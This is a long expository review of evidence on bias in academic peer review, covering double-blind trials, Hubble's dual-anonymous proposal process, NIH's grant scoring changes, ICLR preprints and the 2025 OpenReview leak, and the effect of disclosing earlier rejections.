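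In Blank's trial, the benefit of visible names did not simply rise with an institution's prestige. Hiding names made little difference to authors at top-ranked universities, or to those at colleges and low-ranked universities. Authors at institutions in between did better with names visible, as did foreign authors and those outside academia, according to Tomkins and colleagues' summary. Tomkins and colleagues put the advantage of visible names for top institutions at almost exactly zero in Blank's trial, compared with an odds ratio of 1.58 at WSDM. The two studies differ in field, decade and how papers reached reviewers, so each result may be right for its own setting.

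The journal switched to double-blind review all the same. Laband's *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?* quotes its editor, Orley Ashenfelter, who thought the board had acted because the trial showed that the procedure affected which papers the journal published, even though the nature of any bias was unclear. In 2011 the American Economic Association dropped double-blind review at all its journals. It said in a statement, which appears in Crooked Timber's *Should the American Economic Review drop double anonymous review?* (2011), that search engines made authors easy to identify and that hiding names added to administrative costs. According to Tomkins and colleagues, the association also objected that referees who did not know who the authors were had less information to judge possible conflicts of interest.

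The machine-learning conference ICLR began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2018. Because ICLR publishes its reviews, Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy (2021) could compare scores before and after the change in *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* They measured each paper's prestige by its authors' past citations. They first assumed that any effect would grow steadily with prestige, and found no effect. When they then divided the papers into thirds by prestige, scores for the top third fell significantly between 2017 and 2018, while the other two thirds showed no clear change. Scores did not change significantly in any third from 2018 to 2019, when names were hidden in both years.

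Acceptance rates did not change significantly for any of the three. Sun and colleagues suggest that many papers by prestigious authors were good enough to be accepted without the bonus. In *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Information Matters, 2022), they concede that the effect on bias was weaker than one might hope. The effect is also less certain than an experimental result, because the comparison relies on one year with names visible and anything else that changed in 2018 could have contributed.

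Reviewers also disagreed more once names were hidden. The spread between a paper's three scores grew for the top and middle thirds, and perhaps for the bottom third. A fixed bonus for fame cannot explain this, since adding half a point to all three scores would not change the spread. The spread would grow if reviewers who saw names had treated them as evidence and given less weight to their own noisy impressions of the paper. Hiding names can therefore reduce bias and still increase disagreement, in which case conferences may need more reviewers per paper.

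Sun and colleagues also looked at whether blind review made reviewers more accurate. Papers that ICLR rejected in 2018 collected fewer citations in two years than those it rejected in 2017, as one would expect if blind reviewers were better at spotting weak work. But citations partly measure attention. The researchers also point out that unusual papers often take longer to gather citations, so the same pattern would appear if reviewers were harsher on novel ideas when they couldn't see that a well-known author had proposed them.

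ICLR may have reduced bias more through a change it did not make for fairness. In 2020 it replaced its ten-point scale with one that allowed only four scores, and the link between prestige and acceptance weakened significantly. On a coarse scale, a reviewer who slightly prefers a famous author's paper cannot raise its score by half a point. This too is a comparison between two years, but the remedy is easy to adopt and would work where names cannot be hidden.

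The more recent *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, by Pleskac and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 530 submissions to an academic conference were each reviewed both with and without authors' names. Only 40% of the top-rated submissions were the same under the two systems, partly because of noise in the ratings. Reviews with names visible favoured senior co-authors. An abstract of the same study, *Equity and Fairness of Single- versus Double-Blind Review*, adds that reviews with names hidden were slightly biased against women. Reviewers may have guessed the authors' gender from the text or topic, or the submissions may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

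### Hiding the team behind a telescope proposal

A reviewer can judge the finished work in a paper without knowing who did it, but a proposal describes future work, so it is reasonable to ask whether the team can do it. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI), which allocates time on the Hubble Space Telescope, tried to postpone this question until reviewers had judged the science.

The institute receives more than 1,000 proposals in a typical year and accepts about a fifth. Between 2001 and 2012 it accepted 23% of proposals led by men and 19% of those led by women, according to Strolger and Natarajan (2019) in *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*. The difference in any one year could have been chance, but proposals led by men had the higher acceptance rate in almost every year.

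At first the institute only made names less prominent. It took the lead investigator's name off the front page, then replaced first names with initials, then listed the whole team alphabetically. None of these changes had a significant effect on the outcome, according to *HST TAC* (Reid, 2020), a set of slides by the institute's associate director for science.

In 2017 the institute invited Stefanie Johnson, who studies bias in organisations, and her student Jessica Kirk to watch the panels. They found no gender bias in the grades reviewers gave individually before meeting. But more than half of the discussion in the meetings was about people rather than projects, and they recommended removing the names altogether. The institute did so in 2018, for the proposal round called Cycle 26. The procedure has four steps.

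1. **Rewriting.** Applicants leave out names and avoid phrases that claim earlier work as their own. They can still cite the work and describe what it found. A separate document sets out the team's expertise.
2. **First grading.** Five or six reviewers grade each proposal alone and report any that reveal the team. The institute combines the grades into a ranking and normally drops the bottom 40%.
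3. **Discussion.** A panel of about eight people and a chair discusses and regrades the rest. A member of the institute's staff, known as a leveler, sits in and can stop the conversation if it drifts towards who the applicants might be.
4. **Checking expertise.** Once the ranking is final, the panel can read the expertise documents and flag any team that seems unable to carry out its plan.

Natarajan, who chaired the first review, recalls that one reviewer asked who a team was, because some teams have access to extra data. The panel soon realised that it needed to know which supporting data the project would use, and that the proposal should have included this information. The panel would have overlooked the omission if it had seen a well-known name.

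The last step has rarely mattered. Most panels in the first year did not look at the expertise documents, and by June 2020 no panel had flagged a team. This suggests that an impressive proposal is usually good evidence of a capable team, at least among astronomers who already know how to plan Hubble observations. Assuming the same would be risky in a field where writing a good plan is easier than carrying it out.

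Applicants have also had little trouble complying. The institute excluded two or three proposals for revealing identities in the first three cycles, and STScI's *HST Cycle 33* (2025) lists five such proposals among 833 submissions. In a briefing for reviewers in *HST Cycle 34*, Jones (2026) describes the goal as making the team's identity ambiguous, which falls short of total secrecy, and tells reviewers that the process is not a challenge to work out who applied.

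### Before and after at Hubble

In Cycle 26 women had a higher success rate than men for the first time on record, 8.7% against 8.0%. Johnson and Kirk (2020), in *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, report that women led 138 proposals that year and men led 351, so 12 women and 28 men succeeded. If one fewer woman had succeeded, both rates would have been 8.0%.

Reid explains in *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* that the Cycle 26 review also took place four months later than normal and covered only medium and large observing proposals and archive programmes. Comparing it with earlier years therefore partly means comparing different kinds of proposal.

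Reid's later figures, which are more informative, show that the gap in favour of men averaged 5 percentage points over Cycles 11 to 25 and 1 point over Cycles 26 to 28. With about 1,000 proposals a year, a little over a quarter of them led by women, one year's gap typically varies by nearly 3 points by chance. The average of three years has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A fall of 4 points is more than chance would usually produce, but three years are not enough to be sure of its size. Reid wrote that the procedure was no "magic bullet".

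Johnson and Kirk's statistical analysis is weaker than it seems. They examined 15,545 proposals over 16 cycles and found that the gap shrank significantly, from 5.0 points to 2.4. But only one of their five "after" cycles was fully anonymous, because they included Cycles 22 to 25, when proposals still had names in them. If the gap did shrink over the whole period, much of the change may have come from the milder steps that Reid considered ineffective, or from growing awareness of the problem.

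They also analysed the grades that reviewers gave before meeting. In Cycle 21, men rated proposals led by women slightly worse (by 0.09 standard deviations) than those led by men, but in Cycles 24 to 26 they did not. This change was only just statistically significant. The comparison relies on a single earlier cycle, and fewer than a fifth of the later proposals came from the fully anonymous cycle.

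The change in who leads accepted proposals is more striking. First-time Hubble investigators led 6% of them in Cycle 25, 28% in Cycle 27 and 33% in Cycle 28. The highest share in the seven cycles before reviewers stopped seeing names was 13%. Reviewers may have stopped favouring familiar names, but more newcomers may also have applied once they heard that their names would be hidden. Reid's table gives only accepted proposals, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

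Other observatories have since adopted similar procedures, as has NASA for some of its grants (Berkowitz, 2021, *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction*). *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) covers more than 20,000 proposals to a radio observatory in Chile. After the observatory hid names, the most experienced investigators lost some of their advantage, but first-time applicants continued to receive the poorest ranks. Part of the gap between the two groups probably reflects the proposals themselves, because experience helps people write better ones. ALMA changed other parts of its review at the same time, and the paper presents its findings as descriptive rather than causal.

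All these comparisons have the same weakness. Each observatory changed the rules for everyone at once, so it had no similar proposals reviewed with names attached in the same year. Hubble's institute could have made that comparison by asking a few extra panels, chosen at random, to rank the same proposals with the names restored, without using their rankings in the decisions.

### Visible names without a score for reputation

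Funders can keep names visible and still change how reviewers use them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did this for most research project grants with applications due on or after 25 January 2025. Reviewers had previously given separate scores from 1 to 9 for significance, investigators, innovation, approach and environment. Under the simplified framework, they give one score for the importance of the research and one for its rigour and feasibility. They still judge whether the investigators' expertise and the institution's resources are sufficient for the project, and explain any gap they find, but they no longer score either.

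A famous laboratory and a competent one should therefore get the same answer on that point. This resembles Hubble's final step, where expertise is a threshold to pass and earns no extra credit. But NIH reviewers know who is applying while they judge the science, and they also give an overall score that takes everything into account. Admiration for an investigator could raise the marks for importance and rigour, much as Vernon Smith's name raised reviewers' opinion of his figures and tables.

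Some evidence suggests that what reviewers are asked to assess affects how women fare relative to men. In 2014 the Canadian Institutes of Health Research began running two grant programmes, one that mainly assessed the proposed science and one that mainly assessed the scientist. Johnson and Kirk summarise an analysis of nearly 24,000 applications, in which women did as well as men in the first programme and worse in the second. Applicants chose which programme to enter, so the two groups may have differed.

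By contrast, Williams reports in *Study Finds No Race or Gender Bias in Grant Peer Review* that when researchers changed the investigators' names on real grant proposals, they found no meaningful difference in rankings by race or gender. They did not test the effect of fame, the cue that NIH's framework is best suited to weaken. NIH also introduced the framework for all eligible applications at once, so any later comparison of success rates will have the same problem as Hubble's.

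## Preprints that reveal the authors: the ICLR record

ICLR has hidden authors' names from reviewers since 2018, but it lets authors post their papers online under their names before review begins. Most who do so use arXiv, a free website for preprints, which are papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. Anyone who has read the preprint or searches for the submission's title online can find out who wrote it.

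### How reviewers learn the names

Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers at two double-blind conferences, ICML 2021 in machine learning and the much smaller EC 2021 in economics and computation. Of the respondents, 36% at ICML and 42% at EC said they had deliberately searched online for at least one paper they were reviewing. The survey was anonymous, but only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered it, and people who had searched may have been less willing to reply. The share of individual reviews that followed a search is probably lower than these figures, because a reviewer who searched for only one of several papers was still counted.

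ICML reviewers had already seen 8% of the papers they were assigned that were on arXiv. They had seen 11% of those from the ten top-ranked institutions and 7% of the rest. Authors at higher-ranked institutions were also more likely to post a preprint.

Reviewers can sometimes recognise authors without a preprint, from a paper's topic or the earlier work it builds on. Rastogi and colleagues cite a study of three conferences that asked reviewers to guess who had written each paper. Between 70% and 86% of reviews contained no guess, and reviewers who guessed named at least one author correctly 72% to 85% of the time. If those who made no guess had no idea who wrote the paper, reviewers recognised an author in at most about a quarter of reviews.

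### A public record and a leak

ICLR publishes the reviews, scores, decisions and author names for its submissions, including the rejected ones, so outsiders can study what happens when reviewers can find out who wrote a paper. NeurIPS publishes these records only for papers it accepts.

ICLR runs its reviewing on the website OpenReview. On 27 November 2025 the organisers learned of a bug that exposed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers and circulated them. According to ICLR, outsiders then harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers froze the discussion between authors and reviewers, restored all reviews and scores to what they were before the discussion began, and gave every paper a new area chair.

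Some people responded by calling for open review, with everyone's names visible. These calls prompted *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which measures how much an author's visible reputation changes reviewers' ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues had already studied the next stage, the area chair's decision.

### Equal scores and unequal decisions

Ibrahim and colleagues collected 31,711 ICLR submissions from 2019 to 2025. For each year, they found the average score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance, and kept the 10,416 papers within half a standard deviation of it. Even among these borderline papers, area chairs accepted about 12% at the bottom of the score range and 86% at the top, so the researchers compared papers with equal scores and adjusted for field, length and year.

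They counted a paper as prestigious if at least one author worked at one of the top 25 computer science institutions. The 2019 and 2020 records lack affiliations, so the results on prestige come from later years. They divided the papers into two halves and analysed each separately. At equal scores, area chairs accepted other papers less often than prestigious ones, by 0.5 percentage points in one half and 1.6 points in the other.

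The main analysis found both gaps statistically significant, but it estimated the margin of error from only a handful of yearly conferences. As a stricter check, the researchers shuffled the prestige labels among papers from the same year 9,999 times. The shuffles produced a gap at least as large as the observed one 67% of the time in one half and 20% in the other. These years therefore provide weak evidence of an overall gap.

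They found a much larger gap among papers with a preprint online before the decision. Among these, papers without a top-25 author did 3.4 points worse at equal scores, compared with 0.2 points among papers without a preprint. The reported p-value for the difference is 0.005, but it probably overstates the certainty. With roughly 9,000 borderline papers split four ways, such a difference has a standard error of about 2 points, so chance could easily produce a difference of 3.2 points. The shuffling test covered the overall gap, not this comparison.

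The best evidence for a gap comes from ICLR 2026. The researchers registered their method before collecting any of that year's data and found a gap of 2.8 points among 5,486 borderline papers. Shuffling the labels produced a gap that large only 3.3% of the time.

The leak complicates using 2026 as a replication, however. Normally reviewers can raise their scores after reading the authors' reply. In 2026 the organisers undid those changes, and the new area chairs had to work out how the discussion would have ended. Two papers with the same recorded scores could have had very different replies. If authors at top institutions wrote more convincing replies, perhaps because they could afford extra experiments, chairs would have accepted more of their papers than others with the same scores, even if they ignored names. ICLR (2026) reported that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance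 was similar to earlier years, but that check is too broad to rule out an effect of three points.

In the 2021–2025 data, papers from institutions ranked 11th to 25th had an advantage of 1.7 points over papers from outside the top 25, while papers from the top ten had an advantage of only 0.5 points. If area chairs were deferring to famous institutions, one would expect the top ten to benefit most.

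### Two tests that must agree

A benchmark test compares acceptance rates among papers with equal scores. A gap may come from merits that the scores didn't reflect, so Ibrahim and colleagues added an outcome test, which compares how papers fared later.

If area chairs demand more of papers from less prestigious institutions, only especially good ones will be accepted. Those papers should do better after publication than accepted papers from prestigious institutions. Rejected papers from less prestigious institutions should also do better than rejected papers from prestigious ones, because the stricter standard turns away some that deserved acceptance. Researchers have used similar tests to look for bias in police searches, but they cannot know what drivers who were not searched were carrying. Rejected ICLR papers stay public, so researchers can follow both accepted and rejected papers.

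An outcome test can still mislead because it compares averages, while a standard matters only for papers that barely pass or barely fail. This problem is called infra-marginality. Suppose 200 papers have identical reviewer scores, and the area chair can tell their true quality by reading them. Of the 100 from prestigious institutions, 10 have a quality of 2, 30 of 4, 30 of 6 and 30 of 8. Of the 100 from other institutions, 30 have a quality of 2, 30 of 4, 30 of 6 and 10 of 8. The chair accepts every prestigious paper with a quality of 6 or more. The table compares this with three ways of treating the other papers.

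| Papers | Accepted | Average quality of accepted papers | Average quality of rejected papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestigious institutions | 60% | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Others, same standard | 40% | 6.5 | 3.0 |
| Others, chair rejects a third of the 6s | 30% | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Others, chair rejects all the 6s | 10% | 8.0 | 4.0 |

When the chair applies the same standard to everyone, the decisions are fair, but either test alone would suggest bias. The benchmark test would suggest bias against the less prestigious institutions, because the chair accepts a smaller share of their papers, while the outcome test would suggest bias against the prestigious ones, because their accepted papers are better. Even under the same standard, a group with more strong papers will have both a higher acceptance rate and better accepted papers.

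Gaebler and Goel therefore proposed in 2025 that analysts conclude there is discrimination only if both tests point to the same group. In the table, that happens only when the chair rejects all the 6s from less prestigious institutions. The rule assumes that stronger evidence about a paper indicates higher quality in the same way for both groups. It can also miss real discrimination. For example, a chair who rejects a third of the 6s from less prestigious institutions is treating that group unfairly, but neither its accepted papers nor its rejected ones are better on average than the prestigious group's.

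### No sign of a higher standard

Ibrahim and colleagues ran 27 outcome tests, comparing papers by institutional prestige, by whether the authors worked in a rich Western democracy, and by whether the team seemed, from its members' names, to include a woman. For accepted papers they measured citations, how far the work displaced earlier research, and two kinds of novelty. For rejected papers they also recorded the standing of the journal or conference that eventually published them.

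None of the groups of papers that area chairs accepted less often at equal scores later did reliably better. Among accepted papers, those without a top-25 author received slightly fewer citations than equally scored prestigious papers, by 0.07 standard deviations. Among rejected papers, the gap was 0.10. If chairs had held papers without a top-25 author to a higher standard, those papers should have received more citations than the prestigious ones in both groups.

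The comparison by country shows why the researchers required both tests to agree. Accepted papers from outside rich Western democracies received more citations, which alone would suggest that chairs had held them to a higher standard. But chairs had accepted these papers slightly more often than others with the same scores, so the benchmark test did not support that conclusion.

These results do not show that the review process is unbiased. Ten of the 27 tests had no usable margin of error, including both citation tests for gender. The researchers adjusted for authors' earlier citations, but if famous institutions still attract extra attention, that could hide a higher standard for everyone else.

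Even perfect measures of quality might not show that area chairs used authors' identities, if the chairs used them accurately. In the earlier example, a rational rater gave the same text 6.35 if it came from a famous institution and 6.1 if it did not. A chair who accepts papers with an estimate of at least 6.25 would accept this text from a famous institution and reject it from any other. But if the estimates are accurate, papers that only just pass have an expected quality of 6.25 in both groups, so their later success does not show that the chair used the institution.

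Ibrahim and colleagues think this kind of statistical discrimination could explain their findings. A preprint should not affect what a chair learns from the anonymous manuscript, but it often affects whether the chair knows who wrote it. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot show that any chair looked up or recognised an author.

Chairs also may not have known that a preprint existed. If one chair in five knew who had written a preprinted paper, and only those chairs were influenced, the gap among them would have to be about 16 points to produce an average difference of 3.2. Vernon Smith's name had a larger effect than that on reviewers, but a 16-point gap would be surprising for authors who merely work at a top-25 institution. Either many more chairs knew who the authors were, or part of the difference comes from chance or from which papers authors choose to post.

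### Reputation in the reviewers' ratings

Zhao and colleagues looked for the influence of names one step earlier, in the ratings. They start from a simple model:

*expected rating = average quality of papers at that reputation + (γ × the reputation that reviewers perceive)*

In this model, reviewers perceive an author's actual reputation when names are visible and assume an average one when names are hidden. Ratings may rise with reputation even in blind review, because reputable authors may write better papers. If reputation and quality are related in the same way under both kinds of review, any extra rise when names are visible measures γ, the weight that reviewers give to reputation itself. Visible names raise ratings for authors with above-average reputations and lower them for authors with below-average reputations, without making reviewers more generous overall.

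The researchers used preprints as a stand-in for randomly showing some authors' names and hiding others, which ICLR does not do. They treated an ICLR 2026 paper as open if it was on arXiv before review began on 10 October 2025, and as blind if it was not there before the decisions in January. They excluded papers that appeared in between. This left 5,189 open and 6,700 blind papers with a final decision. They sorted authors' institutions into ten tiers, using a world university ranking for universities and a language model's judgement for companies.

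The slopes below give the change in a paper's average rating, on a scale from 0 to 10, for each step up in tier.

| Whose institution counts | Slope, blind papers | Slope, open papers | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all authors | 0.050 | 0.071 | 0.008 |
| Most reputable author | 0.057 | 0.072 | 0.041 |
| First author | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.306 |

With reputation averaged over all authors, the difference in slopes adds up to 0.19 points between the bottom tier and the top. With the first author's reputation alone, it is only 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. The model gives no reason to prefer one measure over another, and with three tests a p-value of 0.041 is not strong evidence. The slope for blind papers is 70% as steep as for open papers, so most of the link between reputation and ratings exists without a preprint, either because reputable authors write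 better papers or because reviewers recognise them in other ways.

Zhao and colleagues describe these ratings as final scores after discussion, but the organisers had reset them to their earlier values. According to ICLR, the bug did not exist until the discussion period began, so the leak could not have influenced the restored scores.

The effect of reputation was largest near the borderline. Using the most reputable author, each tier raised an open paper's chance of averaging at least 4.5 by 2.5 percentage points. For averages of at least 2 or at least 7, the increase was 0.3 points or less. A small effect can therefore change decisions, because many papers have scores close to the threshold. It does not follow that reviewers defer more to reputation when a paper is borderline. If reputation added the same amount to every rating, the most papers would cross a threshold wherever scores were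 most crowded, as the model predicts. Blind papers showed a similar peak, at about 3.5. (The researchers also ran a simulation with AI reviewers, which belongs with the later discussion of AI judges.)

### Reviewers or area chairs?

Ibrahim and colleagues found almost no difference in scores (about 0.02 standard deviations) between borderline papers with and without a top-25 author. They concluded that the gap arises in the area chair's decision, but Zhao and colleagues found an effect in the scores themselves.

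Both could be right, because selecting papers by their scores removes most of the difference in scores. Suppose scores follow a bell curve, and papers from less prestigious institutions score 0.25 standard deviations lower on average. Among papers within half a standard deviation of the threshold, the gap shrinks to about 0.02 standard deviations. Biased reviewers could move many papers into or out of this borderline range and barely change the gap within it. The small gap in scores is therefore poor evidence that reviewers were unbiased.

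To find out how much each stage contributes, researchers would need to make both comparisons on the same papers. They could first compare the scores of all submissions with and without preprints, then compare the decisions on papers with equal scores.

An earlier study of ICLR's borderline papers found a difference in the opposite direction. In *Association between author metadata and acceptance*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took 1,585 papers from 2017 to 2022 whose authors' institutions ranked in the top 30% on average. They paired each with a paper that had similar scores, reviews and subject matter but came from lower-ranked institutions. Area chairs accepted 51% of the papers from higher-ranked institutions and 54% of the others. The odds ratio was 0.82, with a 95% interval from 0.67 to 1.00, so the result is barely significant. A second comparison, between institutions further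 apart in rank, gave almost the same estimate but was not significant.

Bias among reviewers could help explain this. If reviewers had scored prestigious papers generously, those papers would be slightly weaker than others with the same scores, and a careful chair would reject more of them. The two studies also defined prestige differently. Chen and colleagues averaged the ranks of all the authors' institutions, while Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether any author was at a top-25 institution. But if area chairs had a strong and consistent preference for prestige, it should have appeared under both definitions.

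### Which papers authors choose to post

Both studies compare preprinted papers with one another, so any tendency for authors to post their best work would not by itself explain the results. Selective posting would matter if authors at prestigious institutions were choosier than others, because their preprints would then be better papers, apart from any effect of their names on reviewers.

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied 1,486 ICLR papers from 2018 to 2022 that were online before the reviewing deadline. They matched each with a paper that was not yet online, using features such as topic, length, authors' citations and institutional rank. The papers posted early were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted. But they also received 2.13 times as many citations as their matches over three years, which suggests that the two groups differed in quality or appeal.

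To adjust for this, the researchers used citations as a negative control, an outcome that quality should affect but early posting should not. Suppose preprinted papers are 10 percentage points more likely to be accepted and 8 points more likely to be highly cited. Subtracting 8 from 10 leaves 2 points as the estimated effect of posting. The researchers repeated the calculation with nine definitions of "highly cited". The estimate was below 4 points in seven and indistinguishable from zero in four.

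The method is accurate only if early posting does not itself attract citations. The researchers counted citations from the day each paper first appeared, so preprinted papers did not get a head start. But if posting early helps authors get credit for an idea, the subtraction removes too much and the true effect is larger than estimated.

They found that the benefit of posting did not differ significantly between authors at different institutions. Before the adjustment for quality, posting was associated with an increase of 2.4 points for authors at the top ten institutions, 12.1 points for those at institutions ranked 11th to 100th and 12.2 points for the rest. If posting helps by revealing a prestigious name, authors at the top ten should have gained the most. The estimates don't support Ibrahim and colleagues, but they are too imprecise to refute them.

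The ICML data also don't show the expected pattern, in which visible names strengthen the correlation between an institution's rank and its papers' acceptance. Rastogi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 for papers posted online and 0.16 for the rest.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that authors who posted preprints came from higher-ranked institutions, and they regard their estimate as an upper bound. It may be an upper bound on the average effect of posting, but that average includes many reviewers who never saw the preprint. The effect on a reviewer who knows who wrote the paper could be much larger.

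### What a preprint embargo would gain and cost

Some conferences have restricted preprints to keep authors anonymous. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) did not let authors post or discuss a submission online from a month before the deadline until the end of review, but it dropped this rule in January 2024. Ibrahim and colleagues consider preprint policy a matter of fairness, while Elazar and colleagues doubt that such embargoes are needed to treat different groups of authors fairly.

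If an embargo reduced the estimated gap from 3.4 percentage points to 0.2, area chairs would accept about 32 more of every 1,000 borderline preprinted papers from outside the top 25, though this is an optimistic figure. If the number of places stayed the same, they would have to reject other papers to make room.

An embargo like the ACL's would achieve less, because authors could post before it started. Of the 1,934 ICML submissions on arXiv, 1,016 had appeared more than a month before the deadline. Reviewers had already seen these papers about as often (8.6% of the time) as those posted in the final month (8.1%). Even a complete ban would not stop reviewers from recognising authors by their work.

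The drawbacks of an embargo are more certain than its benefits. Authors would have to wait to share their findings and establish that an idea was theirs. At ICLR 2026, decisions came three and a half months after review began, and 61% of the papers that reached a decision were rejected. Their authors could face another wait at the next conference. An embargo would do much more harm in economics, where publication often takes years. Little-known authors might suffer most from the delay, because they have fewer other ways to get their work noticed.

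Conferences could try easier measures first. ICML and EC had no clear rule against looking up submissions, and Rastogi and colleagues suggest that conferences adopt one and explain it to reviewers. They also suggest asking authors to change the title and reword the abstract for submission, so that a search is less likely to find the preprint. Neither measure would do much about reviewers who have already read the paper.

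Elazar and colleagues call for a randomised trial in which some authors post preprints before review and others wait. This would remove the problem of authors choosing which papers to post, but the trial would need well over 20,000 borderline papers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3.2-point difference in how much posting helps prestigious authors compared with others. That is at least four times as many borderline papers as ICLR had in 2026.

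## Reviewers told of an earlier rejection, and reviewers cited by the paper

A paper can have a reputation separate from its authors'. Researchers often send a rejected paper to another conference within months, and several computer-science conferences have asked them to say so. Organisers hoped to discourage authors from resubmitting weak papers unchanged, and to save reviewers from finding the same faults twice. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) describes some of these policies. In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to declare what they had changed since a rejection. IJCAI, an artificial intelligence conference, made them put the old reviews in front of the paper. When ICFP, a conference on functional programming, let authors upload earlier reviews, nobody did, and it dropped the option in 2020.

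### A note on the first page

To find out whether authors were right to worry, Stelmakh and colleagues ran a randomised experiment. They invited master's and junior PhD students, mostly from five leading American universities, to write one review each, and offered those who did it well a place as reviewers for ICML 2020. They later sent invitations to 52 people, but the offer also served to hide the experiment's purpose.

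Each participant received one of 19 unpublished machine-learning papers, with a short author checklist on its first page. The checklist had one item about computer code, and for a randomly chosen half of the participants it also stated that NeurIPS 2019 had rejected the paper. The researchers analysed 68 reviews by participants who were not told of the rejection and 65 by those who were, comparing reviews of the same paper.

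| Score | Scale | Change with the note | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1 to 10 | −0.78 | −1.30 to −0.24 | 0.036 |
| Quality | 1 to 5 | −0.46 | −0.69 to −0.23 | 0.005 |
| Clarity | 1 to 5 | −0.44 | −0.68 to −0.19 | 0.022 |
| Significance | 1 to 5 | −0.36 | −0.61 to −0.10 | 0.037 |
| Originality | 1 to 5 | −0.21 | −0.40 to −0.03 | 0.105 |

The intervals are probably too narrow. The one for originality excludes zero even though its p-value is 0.105. The researchers calculated the intervals by resampling each paper's few reviewers, and acknowledge that this may understate the uncertainty. The p-values come from shuffling the note among each paper's reviewers, which is more reliable with such small groups. An interval that matched the overall p-value would run from about −1.5 to −0.05. The note probably did lower scores, but the experiment gives only a very rough estimate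 of how much.

Reviewers could judge the writing for themselves, so the lower clarity scores look like another halo effect, as with the ratings of Vernon Smith's figures and tables. Reviewers who expected faults may also have read less patiently.

### Would senior reviewers do the same?

Stelmakh and colleagues warn against applying their result to senior reviewers. Students may defer to a NeurIPS committee they assume knows more, and these students were also being considered for a role, so agreeing with the committee may have felt safe. Experienced reviewers have usually seen good papers rejected, including their own, so an earlier rejection may influence them less.

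But carelessness does not explain the students' behaviour well, since area chairs at ICML later rated the reviews of those who received invitations slightly above the conference average. Experienced people also respond to other reviewers' verdicts. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues in which medical-school faculty scored grant applications and then saw invented scores presented as those of other reviewers. Of the faculty, 47% changed their own scores, and all but one of the changes were towards the invented scores. This is only indirect evidence, since grant reviewers are generally expected to reach a consensus, and the faculty had formed their own opinions first.

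Senior reviewers would probably be affected in the same direction but less strongly, though this is a guess. Even if they were unaffected, the bias would still matter at large conferences. About 35% of ICML 2020's reviewers were fairly junior and had nominated themselves, and every submission went to at least one of them.

### How far one rejection should lower the estimate

An earlier rejection is evidence about a paper if committees do better than chance. How much it should count depends on how often committees reject good work. All the numbers in the following example are invented.

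Suppose that 40 of every 100 submissions are strong and 60 are weak. A committee that doesn't know the papers' histories rejects half of the strong ones (20) and 90% of the weak ones (54), so 27% of the 74 rejected papers are strong. Before reading a paper, a reviewer who learns that it was rejected once should therefore lower the probability that it is strong from 40% to 27%. The drop is modest because most papers are rejected, including half of the strong ones.

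If a second committee also rejects the paper without knowing about the first decision, the probability falls to 17%, and a third such rejection lowers it to 10%. If the second and third committees instead know about the first rejection and simply copy it, their decisions add no information.

| Rejections on record | Probability the paper is strong, if committees judged independently | Probability if later committees copied the first |
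|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 2 | 17% | 27% |
| 3 | 10% | 27% |

Someone who sees three rejections and assumes they were independent will estimate 10% when the right answer is 27%, because they are counting one noisy decision three times. Each new rejection also makes the next more likely.

More realistically, an earlier rejection would make committees harsher, but they would not simply copy it. Suppose committees that know of one turn away 70% of strong papers instead of 50%, and 95% of weak papers instead of 90%. Authors try up to three times. Without knowing the history, committees would eventually accept 35 of the 40 strong papers and 16 of the 60 weak ones. Knowing it, they would accept 30 strong papers and 11 weak ones, so disclosure keeps out five weak papers but also five strong ones. Different numbers would change that ratio, but reviewers who become harsher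 because of a noisy verdict will always turn away some strong papers too.

The example also assumes that the paper stays the same. If the authors have fixed the problems, the rejection applied to an earlier draft. Sometimes, though, little has changed and the paper was unlucky in its first committee. In a recent example from *Position* (2025), which argues that machine-learning conferences should publish refutations of earlier papers, NeurIPS 2024 rejected a paper that later won a best-paper award at ICLR 2025. According to the rejected paper's senior author, its key contributions had not changed significantly in between. The next section covers how often a second committee reverses a decision.

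A panel can overcount an earlier rejection even if each reviewer gives it the right weight. If three reviewers each lower their scores because of it, and the area chair then takes it into account as well, the panel has counted the same evidence four times. It would be better for one person to consider the history once, after the reviewers have given their own opinions. The same applies to an earlier acceptance, which Peters and Ceci's reviewers might have treated as a reason for leniency if they had known about it.

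### Hiding the history or passing it on

Hiding a paper's review history takes almost no effort and keeps the new reviews independent of the old ones. But reviewers must then find known faults again, and authors can keep resubmitting an unchanged paper until they get a lenient panel.

An earlier rejection is also hard to hide when the first conference publishes its rejections, as ICLR does. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review But Are Concerned About Resubmission Bias* (2025), 28.4% of authors said they sometimes avoided conferences that release rejected papers and their reviews. More than half of this group mentioned the risk of bias when they resubmitted. Some respondents reported that they or a close collaborator had substantially revised a paper and then received word-for-word copies of its old public reviews, which is the extreme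 case in the table above. The survey does not show how often this happens, but even a small risk may discourage authors from choosing an open conference.

Conferences can also delay disclosure or restrict it to senior committee members. EMNLP 2019, a conference on language processing, let authors describe a paper's history to senior members only. AISTATS 2017, a conference on artificial intelligence and statistics, obtained reviews from some earlier conferences and showed them to senior members after the initial reviews were complete. Senior members then have more to read and may still give the earlier decision too much weight, but the history doesn't affect reviewers' initial scores.

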